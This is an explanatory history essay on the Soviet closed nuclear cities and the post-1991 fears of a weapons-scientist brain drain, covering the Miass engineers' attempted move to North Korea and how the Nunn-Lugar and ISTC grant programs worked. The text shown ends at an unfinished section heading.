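# The Soviet closed nuclear cities after 1991, the programs against a weapons-scientist brain drain, and what they imply for an isolated AI project

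## The closed nuclear cities before 1991

A closed city is a settlement that people may enter, leave or live in only with official permission. The Soviet Union built dozens of them after the Second World War. Ten held the core of its nuclear weapons program, from the institutes that designed the warheads to the plants that assembled them. For more than four decades the state paid for nearly everything in these ten cities. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, most of that money stopped, and the United States and other governments worried that unpaid specialists would sell what they knew to countries that wanted a bomb. Over the following years those governments paid many of the specialists to do civilian work instead. The episode is also a precedent for what could happen to the knowledge inside an isolated, guarded artificial intelligence project if the government behind it weakened.

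Since 1992, Russian law has called a closed city a ZATO, short for "closed administrative-territorial formation". Many ZATOs have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, puts the number in Russia at 45 in 2009 and 38 in 2019, and attributes the changes to administrative definitions, since the towns themselves changed little.

### Fences, passes and false addresses

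Work on the first nuclear cities began in 1946 and 1947. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, planners wanted sites in dense forest deep in the interior, mostly in the Urals and western Siberia, to hide the plants from spies and make them more likely to survive an atomic attack. Prisoners did much of the building. At least 15 camps of the Gulag, the Soviet forced-labor system, supplied workers, and in late 1947 Ozersk had more than 20,000 prisoners and Sarov about 10,000. Siddiqi argues that the cities took their physical isolation and evasive official language from the camps.

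The table follows Bukharin's list. It includes two fissile materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and making a nuclear explosive requires at least one of them.

| City | Soviet-era name | Founded | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | 1946 | Weapons design; warhead assembly and dismantling |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 | Highly enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 | Plutonium; weapon components |
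| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | Highly enriched uranium until the late 1950s, then warhead assembly and dismantling |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | 1949 | Plutonium; highly enriched uranium; weapon components |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | 1952 | Warhead assembly and dismantling |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | 1955 | Warhead assembly and dismantling |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 | Highly enriched uranium |
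| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1957 | Weapons design |

A closed city was much larger than the town inside it. At Sarov, a double fence enclosed 232 square kilometers, which included the town, large woods and several separate technical areas. Each technical area had two or three fences of its own and armed patrols. Another restricted zone surrounded the outer fence. Its residents needed permits, and outsiders could not stay overnight, hunt or pick mushrooms there.

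The cities did not appear on public maps until 1992. Open documents referred to each one by the name of another town followed by a number, like a post-office box address. Sarov, about 60 kilometers from the town of Arzamas, was first code-named Arzamas-60. The authorities soon changed the number to 16 because they feared that 60 would reveal the location, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

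Strict rules governed who could work in the cities, what they could disclose, and when they could leave. A new worker needed a recommendation from somebody already in the program and a background check by the KGB or one of its predecessors. Bukharin writes that workers signed a promise on arrival not to disclose anything that might help an outsider find the city, including the names of nearby rivers and lakes. Censors read all letters, and residents were not allowed to make private telephone calls to the outside world. At first residents could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment and family emergencies, and security officers checked how long each trip took. By 1954 plant directors could let selected workers out for holidays or study, though workers who spent their holidays inside the city earned a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957 all residents finally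 got passes that let them leave for a day at any time.

Foreign travel remained a privilege for all Soviet scientists. Zinberg (1995) recalls in *The Missing Link?* that the state often granted it as a reward for loyalty to the party, and that the KGB member of a delegation was easy to spot at international meetings.

Secrecy also kept workers from learning about one another's work. Materials had code names that differed from plant to plant and changed from time to time. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran a plutonium workshop at Ozersk, remembered packing the product into boxes without knowing how much was in them. Even later, as the plant's chief engineer, he did not see the production plans, which only the director knew. Most people must have understood little beyond their own step of the work, which would have limited what any one of them could sell.

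### How many people

The usual population figures for the closed cities date from after the Soviet period. The fullest are in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines US government programs for Congress. It cites an estimate by Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom), which ran the nuclear facilities in the 1990s, that about 760,000 people lived in the ten cities and about 122,000 of them, roughly one in six, worked in key nuclear enterprises. The rest were family members, teachers and support staff. Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives a total of 600,000, taken from a Russian newspaper article of September 1998. Minatom's number is probably more reliable, since the ministry ran the plants and counted their employees separately from other residents.

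Sarov's weapons institute was one of the largest, with a staff of about 25,000 in the 1980s, according to the US National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996). But many of them had no knowledge that a foreign weapons program would pay for. The same study cites a working estimate for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work across Russia, in which 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians were at the core of the research and another 40,000 to 50,000 people had knowledge and experience that might interest a hostile state.

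### What the state gave and what residents gave up

Residents of the closed nuclear cities accepted remoteness and control over their movements in return for better living conditions, according to the arms-control analysts Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal in their introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), a survey study of the cities' workers. Residents got higher pay, generally free housing, and a far better choice of food and consumer goods than the rest of the country had, at reasonable prices. These terms let the nuclear enterprises recruit top graduates from the most prestigious universities. Pikayev and Wolfsthal call the cities "islands of relative well-being", mostly in poor regions where living standards were falling during the last Soviet years.

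The physicist Lev Altshuler, who worked at Sarov, said that leading researchers there earned very large salaries for the time and that their families lacked for nothing. Altshuler was one of these researchers, so his account may not be representative, and some cities became comfortable later than others. In its first years, Ozersk had little basic infrastructure, poor living conditions and widespread alcoholism. Its plutonium plant dumped nuclear waste into the Techa River, seriously harming the health of people in the city and in the villages downstream. Conditions improved after Stalin's death in 1953, when architects laid out new apartments, shops and cinemas. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Ozersk's residents at one point owned between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

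Some of what residents valued was not material. The fence also kept strangers out, and one man who grew up in Ozersk remembered his shock at first seeing a beggar, when he was six and on a family trip to another city. Others were proud that the state trusted them. Bukharin thinks that fear of punishment did much to keep the secrets, but that patriotism and a sense of purpose were real too. The best evidence that residents did not simply endure the closure comes from two polls in Ozersk, in 1989 and 1999. Both times residents chose to keep the city closed, although their privileges had shrunk badly by 1999. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if it opened.

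### One payer

The bargain left each city dependent on a single source of income. The state had chosen the sites for concealment and had no reason to consider whether they suited other industries. The pass system kept outside firms away, and the main product, nuclear weapons and the materials for them, had only one lawful customer. In an account included in the GAO audit, a former official of a US aid program wrote that virtually all inhabitants were employees of the institutes or their dependents. This is slightly overstated, because teachers and shop workers lived there too, but their livelihoods came from the same government spending.

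A worker who left a closed nuclear city would have had to give up free housing and well-stocked shops for the housing and shops available to ordinary Soviet citizens. Soviet institute directors were traditionally responsible for the welfare of their staff. The National Research Council gives this as one reason why many directors in the 1990s kept people they could no longer afford. The cities that built Soviet missiles had grown up in or near open cities and under fewer restrictions, so their engineers presumably had other employers within reach. Residents of the nuclear cities had no real prospect of finding new jobs where they lived when funding fell after 1991 and wages arrived months late.

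### Brain drain and its routes

"Brain drain" usually means the emigration of educated people. Zinberg notes that the phrase connotes permanent departure, and that observers disagreed over whether it fitted the scientists leaving the former Soviet Union. The usual meaning is also a poor guide to the spread of weapons knowledge. Zinberg points out that if five emigrating scientists and engineers go to work for Iran or Libya, the result is the same whether 100 or 100,000 emigrated in total. The concern about the nuclear cities was that weapons knowledge would pass to other states or groups, whether the expert emigrated, traveled or worked from home. In the history that follows, "brain drain" has this meaning.

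This definition excludes a theoretical physicist who takes a professorship in Minnesota and a weapons engineer who quits to go into business in Moscow. However, the National Research Council concluded that moves out of science like the engineer's had hurt Russian research more than emigration had.

Emigration is the most visible way for expertise to leave a country, and Soviet exit controls were aimed at it. But an expert can also keep a home and a job in Russia and sell advice on short trips abroad, which PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, includes in its account of brain drain. *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise* (Moody, 1997) also describes "contract emigration", in which a specialist takes a research job abroad and repeatedly extends the contract.

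Other routes do not require the expert to travel. A scientist can solve problems for a foreign client by e-mail, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Expertise Being Sold for "Peanuts"* reports a Russian social psychologist's view that much of the brain drain took this form by the late 1990s. Someone with access to files can sell documents without having any expertise. The buyer's own people can also come to Russia to learn. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, thinks that governments neglected these incoming students because they were watching for scientists leaving.

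The old controls in the closed cities had restricted most of these routes. Exit permits limited emigration and travel, while censorship and the telephone ban made it very hard to work for a foreigner from home. Computers and fax machines changed this, and Pikayev and Wolfsthal, in their introduction to Tikhonov, judged that transfers by such means were hard to detect or stop. Some controls outlasted the Soviet Union. Moody reported that as late as 1997 the authorities were still monitoring e-mail and telephone calls, and Russia still restricted emigration by people who knew state secrets.

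### Fissile material, documents and skill

Guards can lock up plutonium and enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect a theft by weighing what is left. An inventory can't detect the spread of knowledge, because a scientist who explains something to a foreign colleague still knows it afterward. International controls developed around the material. Moody attributes this to the premise that a country without fissile material cannot have a bomb, however much its scientists know, and observes that no comparable system of safeguards ever developed for expertise. The premise is sound as far as it goes, but it treats material and knowledge as more separate than they are. Each makes the other more valuable to a buyer, and Carrigan points out that people with the right knowledge can produce more material.

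Knowledge can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so a document or computer file can carry it. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, held by people and teams who learned it through practice. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. The Berkeley group that invented it published many papers on it, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had trained at Berkeley. Tacit knowledge can also become less scarce with time. A standard method for copying DNA once depended on a technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", but manufacturers later built much of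 that skill into a machine that laboratories can now buy.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to be fatal to a weapons program, but that it means more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. A stolen file would therefore usually be worth less to a buyer without an experienced person to explain it. Because such skill passes best face to face, a visit should help more than e-mails. It is less certain how much hired foreigners add. Moody believed that outside experts had helped Iraq get past setbacks that would otherwise have been too costly, though Iraq never completed a weapon. Carrigan studied the countries that did succeed or came close, and found that they almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and brought them home.

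## 1991 to 1993: the loss of state funding and the first alarm

After 1991 the Russian state could no longer pay for the closed nuclear cities as the Soviet Union had. The end of the Cold War also removed the need for most new warheads. In their introduction to Tikhonov, Pikayev and Wolfsthal mention falling work orders alongside the cuts in state funding. Inflation then destroyed much of the value of the remaining funding. The Russian government freed most prices in January 1992, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold over the year, so an institute that received its full budget could still be unable to pay its bills by autumn.

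State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes the lecture. The figure is presumably adjusted for inflation, since almost every sum in rubles rose in those years. It covers Russian science as a whole, so the weapons institutes may have lost more or less.

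Some of this contraction was overdue. The National Research Council judged that Soviet leaders had expanded science beyond what the economy could support, through a bureaucracy that rewarded growth and whose officials did not know what its institutes cost. In 1991, Russia's roughly 4,000 institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compared Russia with countries of similar wealth and estimated that it could afford 350,000 to 400,000 researchers. Even a competent and solvent government would probably have had to cut at least 60 percent of the jobs.

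The weapons institutes lost a smaller share of their staff than the civilian ones. Sarov's institute went from about 25,000 staff in the 1980s to 20,000 in the mid-1990s, a fall of a fifth, while the civilian Lebedev Physics Institute lost more than a quarter of its staff after 1990. Keeping most of its staff strained Sarov's budget, which had fallen dramatically but still had to support nearly as many people. The National Research Council found growing frustration, "and even desperation", among the staff of such institutes.

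### What officials feared, and why

In late 1991, the US Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), written for Congress, lists fears that nuclear materials, technology, expertise or even complete weapons would spread to other countries.

Officials elsewhere were worried too. In March 1993 a South African vice admiral, A. G. Malherbe, wrote in a military magazine that scientists from the former Eastern bloc were now available on the free market, and that this made terrorists more likely to get chemical and biological weapons. The article appears in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Proliferation Issues* (1993), a US government digest of foreign media. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service reported that year that North Korea was looking abroad for specialists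 who could help make its missile industry a competitive exporter.

Officials had good evidence that buyers existed. In January 1992 Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that North Korea's nuclear and missile programs were the most urgent threat to US security in East Asia, and that North Korea depended on arms sales for much of its hard currency. North Korea was then developing the Nodong-1, a missile with a range of about 1,000 kilometers. A Pentagon analyst thought it could not finish the missile without a lot of foreign technology, especially for guidance. Soviet missile engineers had the necessary expertise.

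There was much less evidence that specialists were leaving. Pikayev and Wolfsthal write that countries of concern had invited nuclear physicists to work for them, but say they knew of no concrete evidence that any of them had accepted. Some publications printed sensational totals for emigrating scientists, but Russia's Centre for Science Research and Statistics, which collected the official data, said that "the origin of these data is a mystery".

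Russian officials sometimes erred toward reassurance instead. Georgy Kairov, a spokesman for Minatom, told The Moscow Times that the ministry "definitely" knew that no specialist who had worked in nuclear weapons production, or who had secret information useful for making such weapons, had left the country. Minatom had an interest in saying so, and could hardly have known this about every retired employee. The claim also did not cover missile engineers, who worked for other organizations.

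### How many people mattered

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 people were at the core of Russian weapons research and that 40,000 to 50,000 more had useful knowledge. The center, an intergovernmental body, would later pay many of them to do civilian research. The National Research Council got the estimates from Glenn Schweitzer, the center's executive director at the time, and warned that estimates varied.

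These numbers are rough. The top of the core estimate is double the bottom, and the larger group is even harder to define because it depends on what might interest a hostile state. A country that already had a weapons program might want only a few senior designers, but one starting from nothing could learn a lot from an experienced machinist. The ISTC also had some reason to count generously, because it existed to help the people it was counting.

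Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that the threat extended well beyond scientists to highly skilled technicians, retirees, and administrative and support staff who could provide sensitive information. Estimates based on staff lists would miss retirees, so an institute that cut its payroll would appear to have fewer people with dangerous knowledge when it had only stopped paying some of them.

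The estimates are still useful for judging the scale of the problem. The core group was 1 or 2 percent of Russia's scientists and engineers in 1991. Foreign governments could not have rescued all of Russian science, but they could realistically consider supporting a group of that size.

### The engineers from Miass

The best-known attempt to hire Soviet weapons specialists as a group took place in Miass, a missile-building city in the Urals. The Makeyev Design Bureau there was responsible for submarine-launched ballistic missiles and for the Scud, a shorter-range land-based missile. North Korea's missile program depended on modified Scuds, which it made and exported, so the bureau's engineers knew that family of missiles.

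The most detailed record is the *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments*, a collection of news reports from several countries compiled by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research center. North Korea seems to have tried official channels first. In August 1990 the Soviet Union signed a contract to provide it with 200 rocket experts, but reportedly canceled the contract in exchange for a South Korean loan when Moscow and Seoul established normal relations. According to CNS, North Koreans approached Anatoliy Rubtsov, a Russian solid-state physicist, at a seminar in Beijing in April 1991. Their embassy in Moscow then paid him to recruit Russian scientists. The accounts of the contract and the Beijing meeting both come from a single 1994 report by a South Korean news agency, so they are less certain than the events that followed.

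Rubtsov began recruiting in Miass in February 1992, posing as a Russian government official. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month, when the average Russian wage was worth a few tens of dollars. At least 60 specialists eventually became involved. In August, ten of them flew to North Korea to check that the offer was real.

On 15 October 1992 Russian police stopped 32 engineers about to fly to North Korea from Sheremetyevo-2, Moscow's international airport. Pikayev and Wolfsthal write that the authorities took the engineers off the plane itself. On 5 November the authorities stopped a second group, bringing the total of detained missile specialists to 64. They held the October group for two months at a rest house near Moscow, and by January 1993 its members were back in Miass.

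The Russian government also put pressure on North Korea. According to a *Washington Post* report that CNS cites, Deputy Foreign Minister Georgy Kunadze threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists. Kunadze may have preferred to keep the matter quiet. His account of his talks in Pyongyang to the Russian news agency ITAR-TASS, published in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Proliferation Issues* (1993), covered nuclear inspections, North Korea's debts and an old defense treaty, but did not mention the engineers.

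#### Whose project was it?

The engineers did not accept that they had tried to sell secrets. Andrei Kolesnikov, who reported on them for *Moscow News* in April 1993, described the plan as "intended state aid to North Korea" and wrote that they were sure somebody had betrayed them. They apparently believed they had joined a government project and the government had then turned on them. Most newspapers reported that Rubtsov was working for North Korea and had lured badly paid engineers with dollars. Yuriy Bessarabov, an expert at a Russian defense firm, also blamed low wages, and said the group was going to train staff for North Korea's strategic weapons programs.

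The engineers had some reason for their belief. Moscow had reportedly agreed to send 200 rocket experts only two years earlier, and nobody had stopped ten of the group from traveling to North Korea in August. But a recruiter posing as an official would have given them the same impression, so their sincerity is not evidence that the state had approved the trip.

An article reposted on the military forum DefenceTalk, *North Korea deploy new missiles*, cites reports that the Ministry of General Machine Building and the Ministry of Security had both approved the travel. This is weak evidence, because the reports are unnamed and the Ministry of General Machine Building was a Soviet body that no longer existed when Rubtsov's recruits tried to leave. In the same article, the specialists say they were hired to help with a space launcher called Zyb. A *Washington Post* report reprinted by the South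 African news site IOL uses that name for a submarine missile that Makeyev had designed. If both are right, the civilian project the specialists described was probably close to a weapon.

Moscow had diplomatic reasons to stop the flights that autumn. *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Radchenko 2015) describes a government that had turned sharply against Pyongyang, partly in the hope of winning South Korean loans. President Boris Yeltsin visited Seoul to seek credits in November 1992, within weeks of the airport detentions. Radchenko does not connect the two events, but the arrival of 64 missile engineers in Pyongyang would have been very embarrassing for Yeltsin. The detentions may have had as much to do with diplomacy as with any settled policy on weapons knowledge.

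#### Conflicting reports

Accounts also differ on the date of the detentions and the number of people detained. The *Washington Post* report gives the summer of 1993 and more than 60 scientists and family members, while the forum article gives December 1992 and 20 specialists. The dates and numbers in the CNS chronology are more likely to be right, because they come from news reports published within a few months of the events.

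Other reports concerned nuclear physicists, including 36 whom the authorities supposedly stopped at Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east. CNS treats them as a separate group from the missile engineers, and notes that in other reports they were leaving from Moscow and that Khabarovsk reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea. Some of these stories could be garbled versions of the Miass case. The detentions may not have stopped everyone, since intelligence officials later concluded, according to the *Washington Post*, that some of the Makeyev scientists did get to North Korea.

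### Few emigrants, many departures

Recorded emigration from Russian science was small. The Centre for Science Research and Statistics counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from science and scientific services between 1990 and 1993, including employees with any level of education. Of the 35,000 people who emigrated from all sectors in the second half of 1992, only 67 held a candidate degree, roughly equivalent to a Western PhD, and 7 held the higher Russian doctorate.

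Far more people left science than left Russia. The OECD estimated that the number of scientists and engineers in Russian institutes fell from nearly a million in 1991 to between 650,000 and 750,000 in 1994. Emigration at the recorded rate would explain only about 2 percent of that loss. Most of the rest must have retired or taken other work in Russia. Institute directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had gone into nontechnical commercial jobs. Younger scientists were the most likely to leave, and several directors said the average age of their scientists was by then over 50.

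The official count missed some departures because many scientists went abroad on temporary arrangements, and nobody knew how many would return. At the Ioffe Institute, about 100 of 1,200 scientists were working abroad at any given time. If other institutes were similar, far more Russian scientists were working in foreign laboratories than were counted in the emigration figures. But most of them were presumably doing ordinary civilian research.

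These figures are good evidence against the mass exodus that some of the early publicity implied, but much weaker evidence about the sale of weapons knowledge. If all 64 of the Miass specialists had reached North Korea and stayed, they would have added only about 3 percent to a typical year's emigration from science, too little to stand out in the statistics. The totals also do not record who left or what they knew. The Institute for Applied Microbiology, which had worked on biological weapons in Soviet times, lost half of its staff after 1991, or about 1,350 people. The National Research Council's interviews there supported the view that leading researchers were among the first to go. Most of them may well have gone into business, but national statistics could not confirm it.

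### Barriers to a sale

The early alarm was based on simple supply and demand. Russia had tens of thousands of specialists who needed money, and several governments were willing to pay for what they knew, so sales seemed likely to follow. Parachini and colleagues argue that this reasoning leaves out the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of actual cases low.

The Miass case illustrates several such barriers. North Korea needed a Russian intermediary to find the engineers and win their confidence. The engineers did not trust the offer until some had visited the country. This took months and gave the authorities more time to learn of the plan. A large group then had to pass through an international airport, where the police stopped it. Moscow also had enough influence over Pyongyang to demand a promise to stop recruiting. Rubtsov also posed as an official, which suggests that at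 least some of the engineers would have refused to work for a foreign government without their own government's approval.

However, within months, one recruiter in one city found at least 60 people willing to move to one of the most isolated countries in the world, so the small number of known cases does not mean that few specialists were tempted. Known cases are also an unreliable measure of the barriers, because most of the obstacles in the Miass case applied to people who traveled, and travelers are the easiest to catch. An engineer who stayed in Miass and answered a foreign client's questions by fax would have avoided the airport and might never have been counted.

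## 1991 to 1996: Nunn-Lugar money and the International Science and Technology Center

The first large sum of American money for these problems came from the defense budget. The Nunn-Lugar law, known by the names of its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, took effect on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. It was part of the U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991). The Senate had passed it by 86 votes to 8, according to the Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, which is critical of the program. The law let the president transfer up to $400 million from Defense Department accounts for 1992, so Congress did not have to find new money.

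Congress listed "weapons know-how," along with weapons and their components, among the things that might spread from Soviet territory. But the program it authorized dealt mostly with hardware. American money could help destroy weapons, move and guard them until they were destroyed, and set up "verifiable safeguards" against proliferation. The law did not mention pay for scientists, and Congress wanted the administration to use American technology and technicians wherever feasible.

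The program had enough money at first. According to GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), most of the $400 million had still not been assigned to specific projects in July 1992. The U.S. Congress nevertheless raised the limit to $800 million for 1992 and 1993 together, and kept adding to it. The table uses figures from GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), an audit of the whole program, to compare what the Defense Department had told Congress it meant to spend with what it had paid out by 8 May 1995.

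| Purpose | Planned ($ million) | Share of plan | Paid out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying and dismantling weapons | 550 | 47% | 49 |
| Securing weapons and nuclear materials, export controls | 318 | 27% | 64 |
| Converting defense industry to civilian work | 163 | 14% | 24 |
| Science centers | 61 | 5% | 21 |
| Other | 80 | 7% | 19 |
| Total | 1,172 | 100% | 177 |

The program paid weapons scientists mainly through two science centers, a large one in Moscow and a smaller one in Kyiv. The centers accounted for 5 percent of planned spending but 12 percent of the money paid out, presumably because transferring money to a grant-making body is quicker than designing and building a storage site. Not all of that money had reached scientists. The Moscow center had received $20.9 million from the United States, but after about a year of operation it had spent only $2.8 million on salaries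 and related project costs.

Scientists cost little to employ, so their small share of the money does not necessarily mean neglect. Russia estimated that one storage facility for nuclear material at Mayak, the plutonium plant at Ozersk, would cost $677 million, 11 times the amount planned for all the science centers. But the Defense Department was also spending up to $60 million on housing for retiring missile officers and the factories to build it, about as much as it planned to spend on the scientists.

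### Two years from proposal to first grant

In 1991 Germany became the first Western country to propose an international program to support Soviet weapons scientists, according to the National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996). In February 1992 Germany, the United States and Russia jointly proposed the International Science and Technology Center. The European Community soon took Germany's place, Japan joined, and the four parties signed an agreement in Moscow on 27 November 1992. The center did not approve its first grants until March 1994.

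The first delay came in mid-1992. Victor Alessi, the first American member of the center's board, and Ronald Lehman, its chairman, recall in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) that the negotiations slowed while officials translated the text into all the official languages of the European Community. The translation did not take long, but the delay was enough for the agreement to get caught in the growing conflict between President Yeltsin and Russia's parliament, then called the Supreme Soviet.

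As many as five parliamentary committees debated the agreement. Opponents argued that diplomatic immunity would let the center's staff spy without fear of punishment, and that the audit rules would let foreigners into highly sensitive sites. They also thought the agreement did too little to protect Russian inventions, and that a clause letting the center earn a profit would allow illegal currency dealing. The worry about access was reasonable, because foreign governments could not check how an institute spent their money without sending people into it, and many of these institutes designed weapons.

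The government eventually promised not to change the center's statute without consulting parliament. But Yeltsin dissolved the Supreme Soviet in the autumn of 1993, before it had ratified the agreement. On 27 December the four parties signed a protocol that allowed them to apply the agreement provisionally. The protocol entered into force on 2 March 1994, according to *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The new parliament, the Duma, had still not approved the agreement in 1998. The center therefore depended on the Russian executive's consent, which Russia later withdrew.

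During the wait, Schweitzer, the center's first director, negotiated for offices in a Minatom institute in Moscow and began collecting proposals, so the board could approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting.

Until then, weapons scientists had to live on what their institutes could pay. The National Research Council often heard that a mid-level researcher earned $100 a month. When an institute won an outside contract, it usually spent the money on overdue wages and rarely on raises.

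Some foreign help came sooner, but it was mostly for people other than weapons scientists. The International Science Foundation, a private fund started by the financier George Soros, made over 25,000 emergency grants of $500 to support basic research soon after its creation in 1992. Each was worth five months of a mid-level salary. American weapons laboratories began joint work with Sarov almost as soon as the Soviet Union collapsed and saw how bad conditions were there, but Alessi and Lehman write that the United States could not offer major financial support at that stage.

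The ISTC thus played no part in keeping Sarov's specialists at home in 1992 and 1993, when fear of a brain drain was greatest. Exit controls, what was left of their state wages and their own reluctance to leave are more likely explanations.

### How a grant worked

One Sarov project used a laser to find leaks in gas pipelines by comparing how much light the gas absorbed at two wavelengths. The team hoped to sell the technique to Gazprom, the Russian gas company, and was working with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The project is one of several described in the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996).

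A team like this first wrote a proposal that listed the participants and budgeted for salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overhead. Few of the scientists had competed for money before, and the center's project managers spent a lot of time helping them. ISTC's *Statute*, which the board adopted in March 1994, capped overhead at 10 percent of direct costs, not counting equipment and travel. If a project spent $200,000 on salaries and materials, the institute could receive at most $20,000 for heating, electricity and administration.

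The institute then sent the proposal to a Russian government agency for clearance. The center gave the government 30 days to reply, but no project could go to the board without the government's explicit consent. Russian officials also certified which participants had weapons expertise. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of how the State Department oversaw the centers, found that the department could not independently verify these certifications. Clearance also gave Russia control over whom the center could reach. As of 2001, four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defense had never submitted a proposal.

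The center then sent each proposal for scientific review to advisers from every party, who could each ask up to three experts for an opinion. The American experts came mainly from the national laboratories. The advisers had 30 days to respond, but in 1996 the center admitted that meeting the deadlines was "difficult or impossible" for them.

Each funding party chose which projects to pay for, alone or with others, instead of paying into a common pool. In the United States, the State, Defense and Energy departments checked each proposal for conflicts with American policy and for possible military uses. They once rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

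The United States also required 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons-related experience, under a rule called the Purity of Objective Criteria. Sarov's projects averaged about 24 scientists each, and a team of that size would have needed at least 15 with such experience. The ISTC set no minimum. By 2001 the American threshold was half the team, and a proposal that met it could still fail for lack of money. Before one board meeting that year, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31.

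After approval, the center and the institute signed a binding agreement and work could begin. The scientists filled in timesheets, and every quarter the institute sent the center a financial report and a technical one. The center checked the financial report and then deposited each person's pay directly into a personal bank account, so the institute could not take a cut. In 1995 the institute received its overhead payment only after the project had finished successfully.

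At least once during each project, staff from the center spent a day at the institute, where they interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at the results. Pentagon auditors also examined a sample of the American-funded projects, 84 of them in 1999 and 2000. They found that some scientists had charged for the days budgeted instead of the days they worked, although many of these scientists had probably worked more than they claimed. The worst violation staff at the Kyiv center could recall was by a scientist who had charged for time in the hospital, and he paid the money back. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had worked the time they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

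#### Tax exemption and access

Tax exemption increased what the grants could buy. Under the ISTC statute, the center paid no taxes in Russia, and project budgets could not include any. The exemption covered income tax on the scientists' pay, value added tax and customs duties. The United States, Europe and Japan also declined to pay pension and social insurance contributions, which Russia agreed to count as part of its own contribution to each project.

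A drawback of this arrangement was that the center provided no social benefits, so scientists had to stay on the staff of a weapons institute to keep theirs. Officials told GAO in 1995 that this was why grant holders kept their old jobs.

The rules on access were a compromise. The center and any party that paid for a project could inspect all of the project's activities with at least 20 days' notice. The project agreement specified which parts of the site, equipment, records and staff the inspectors could see, and the institute could close off whatever was unrelated. The institute also had to keep project records for up to two years after the work ended.

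At Sarov, some key equipment was in classified areas, and some officials there suspected that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were seeking sensitive technology. The American auditors complained that the advance notice gave teams time to hide problems.

### What the grants paid

By March 1996 the ISTC had funded 236 projects involving more than 12,000 scientists in five countries. About two-thirds of the scientists came from nuclear weapons work. The United States had committed $64 million by then, the European Union $53.5 million and Japan $17 million, not counting the salaries of the staff they sent to run the center.

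At Sarov, about 50 projects supported some 1,200 scientists for about half their time, equivalent to 600 full-time jobs at an institute with 20,000 staff. The center treated 220 days as a full working year, so half-time work was 110 days. In 2001 GAO put the average pay for a senior weapons scientist at $20 to $22 a day, tax free. At that rate, a half-time scientist would earn $2,200 to $2,420 a year, about twice the $1,200 a mid-level researcher would have earned from an institute that paid on time. Rates in 1996 may have been lower, and junior staff presumably earned less.

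At this rate, paying all 1,200 scientists would have cost between $2.6 million and $2.9 million a year. The full cost was higher because projects also paid for equipment, travel and overhead. Alessi and Lehman give the average project as roughly $320,000 over 30 months, or $128,000 a year, so fifty such projects would cost $6.4 million a year. Sarov's share was probably smaller, because it was only a partner in many of the projects and the other institutes also had to be paid. Even $6.4 million is less than 2 percent of what Congress had made available for 1992.

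Half-time support was generous by later standards. In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the two centers, nearly half of them for 50 days or fewer. The midpoints of GAO's ranges for days worked give an average of about 70 days, or roughly $1,500 in pay for the year. The average Russian worker, on about $4 a day, would have earned $880 in 220 days. A typical grant was a good supplement to a scientist's income, but the scientist spent most of the year on something else.

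### Did the grants subsidize weapons institutes?

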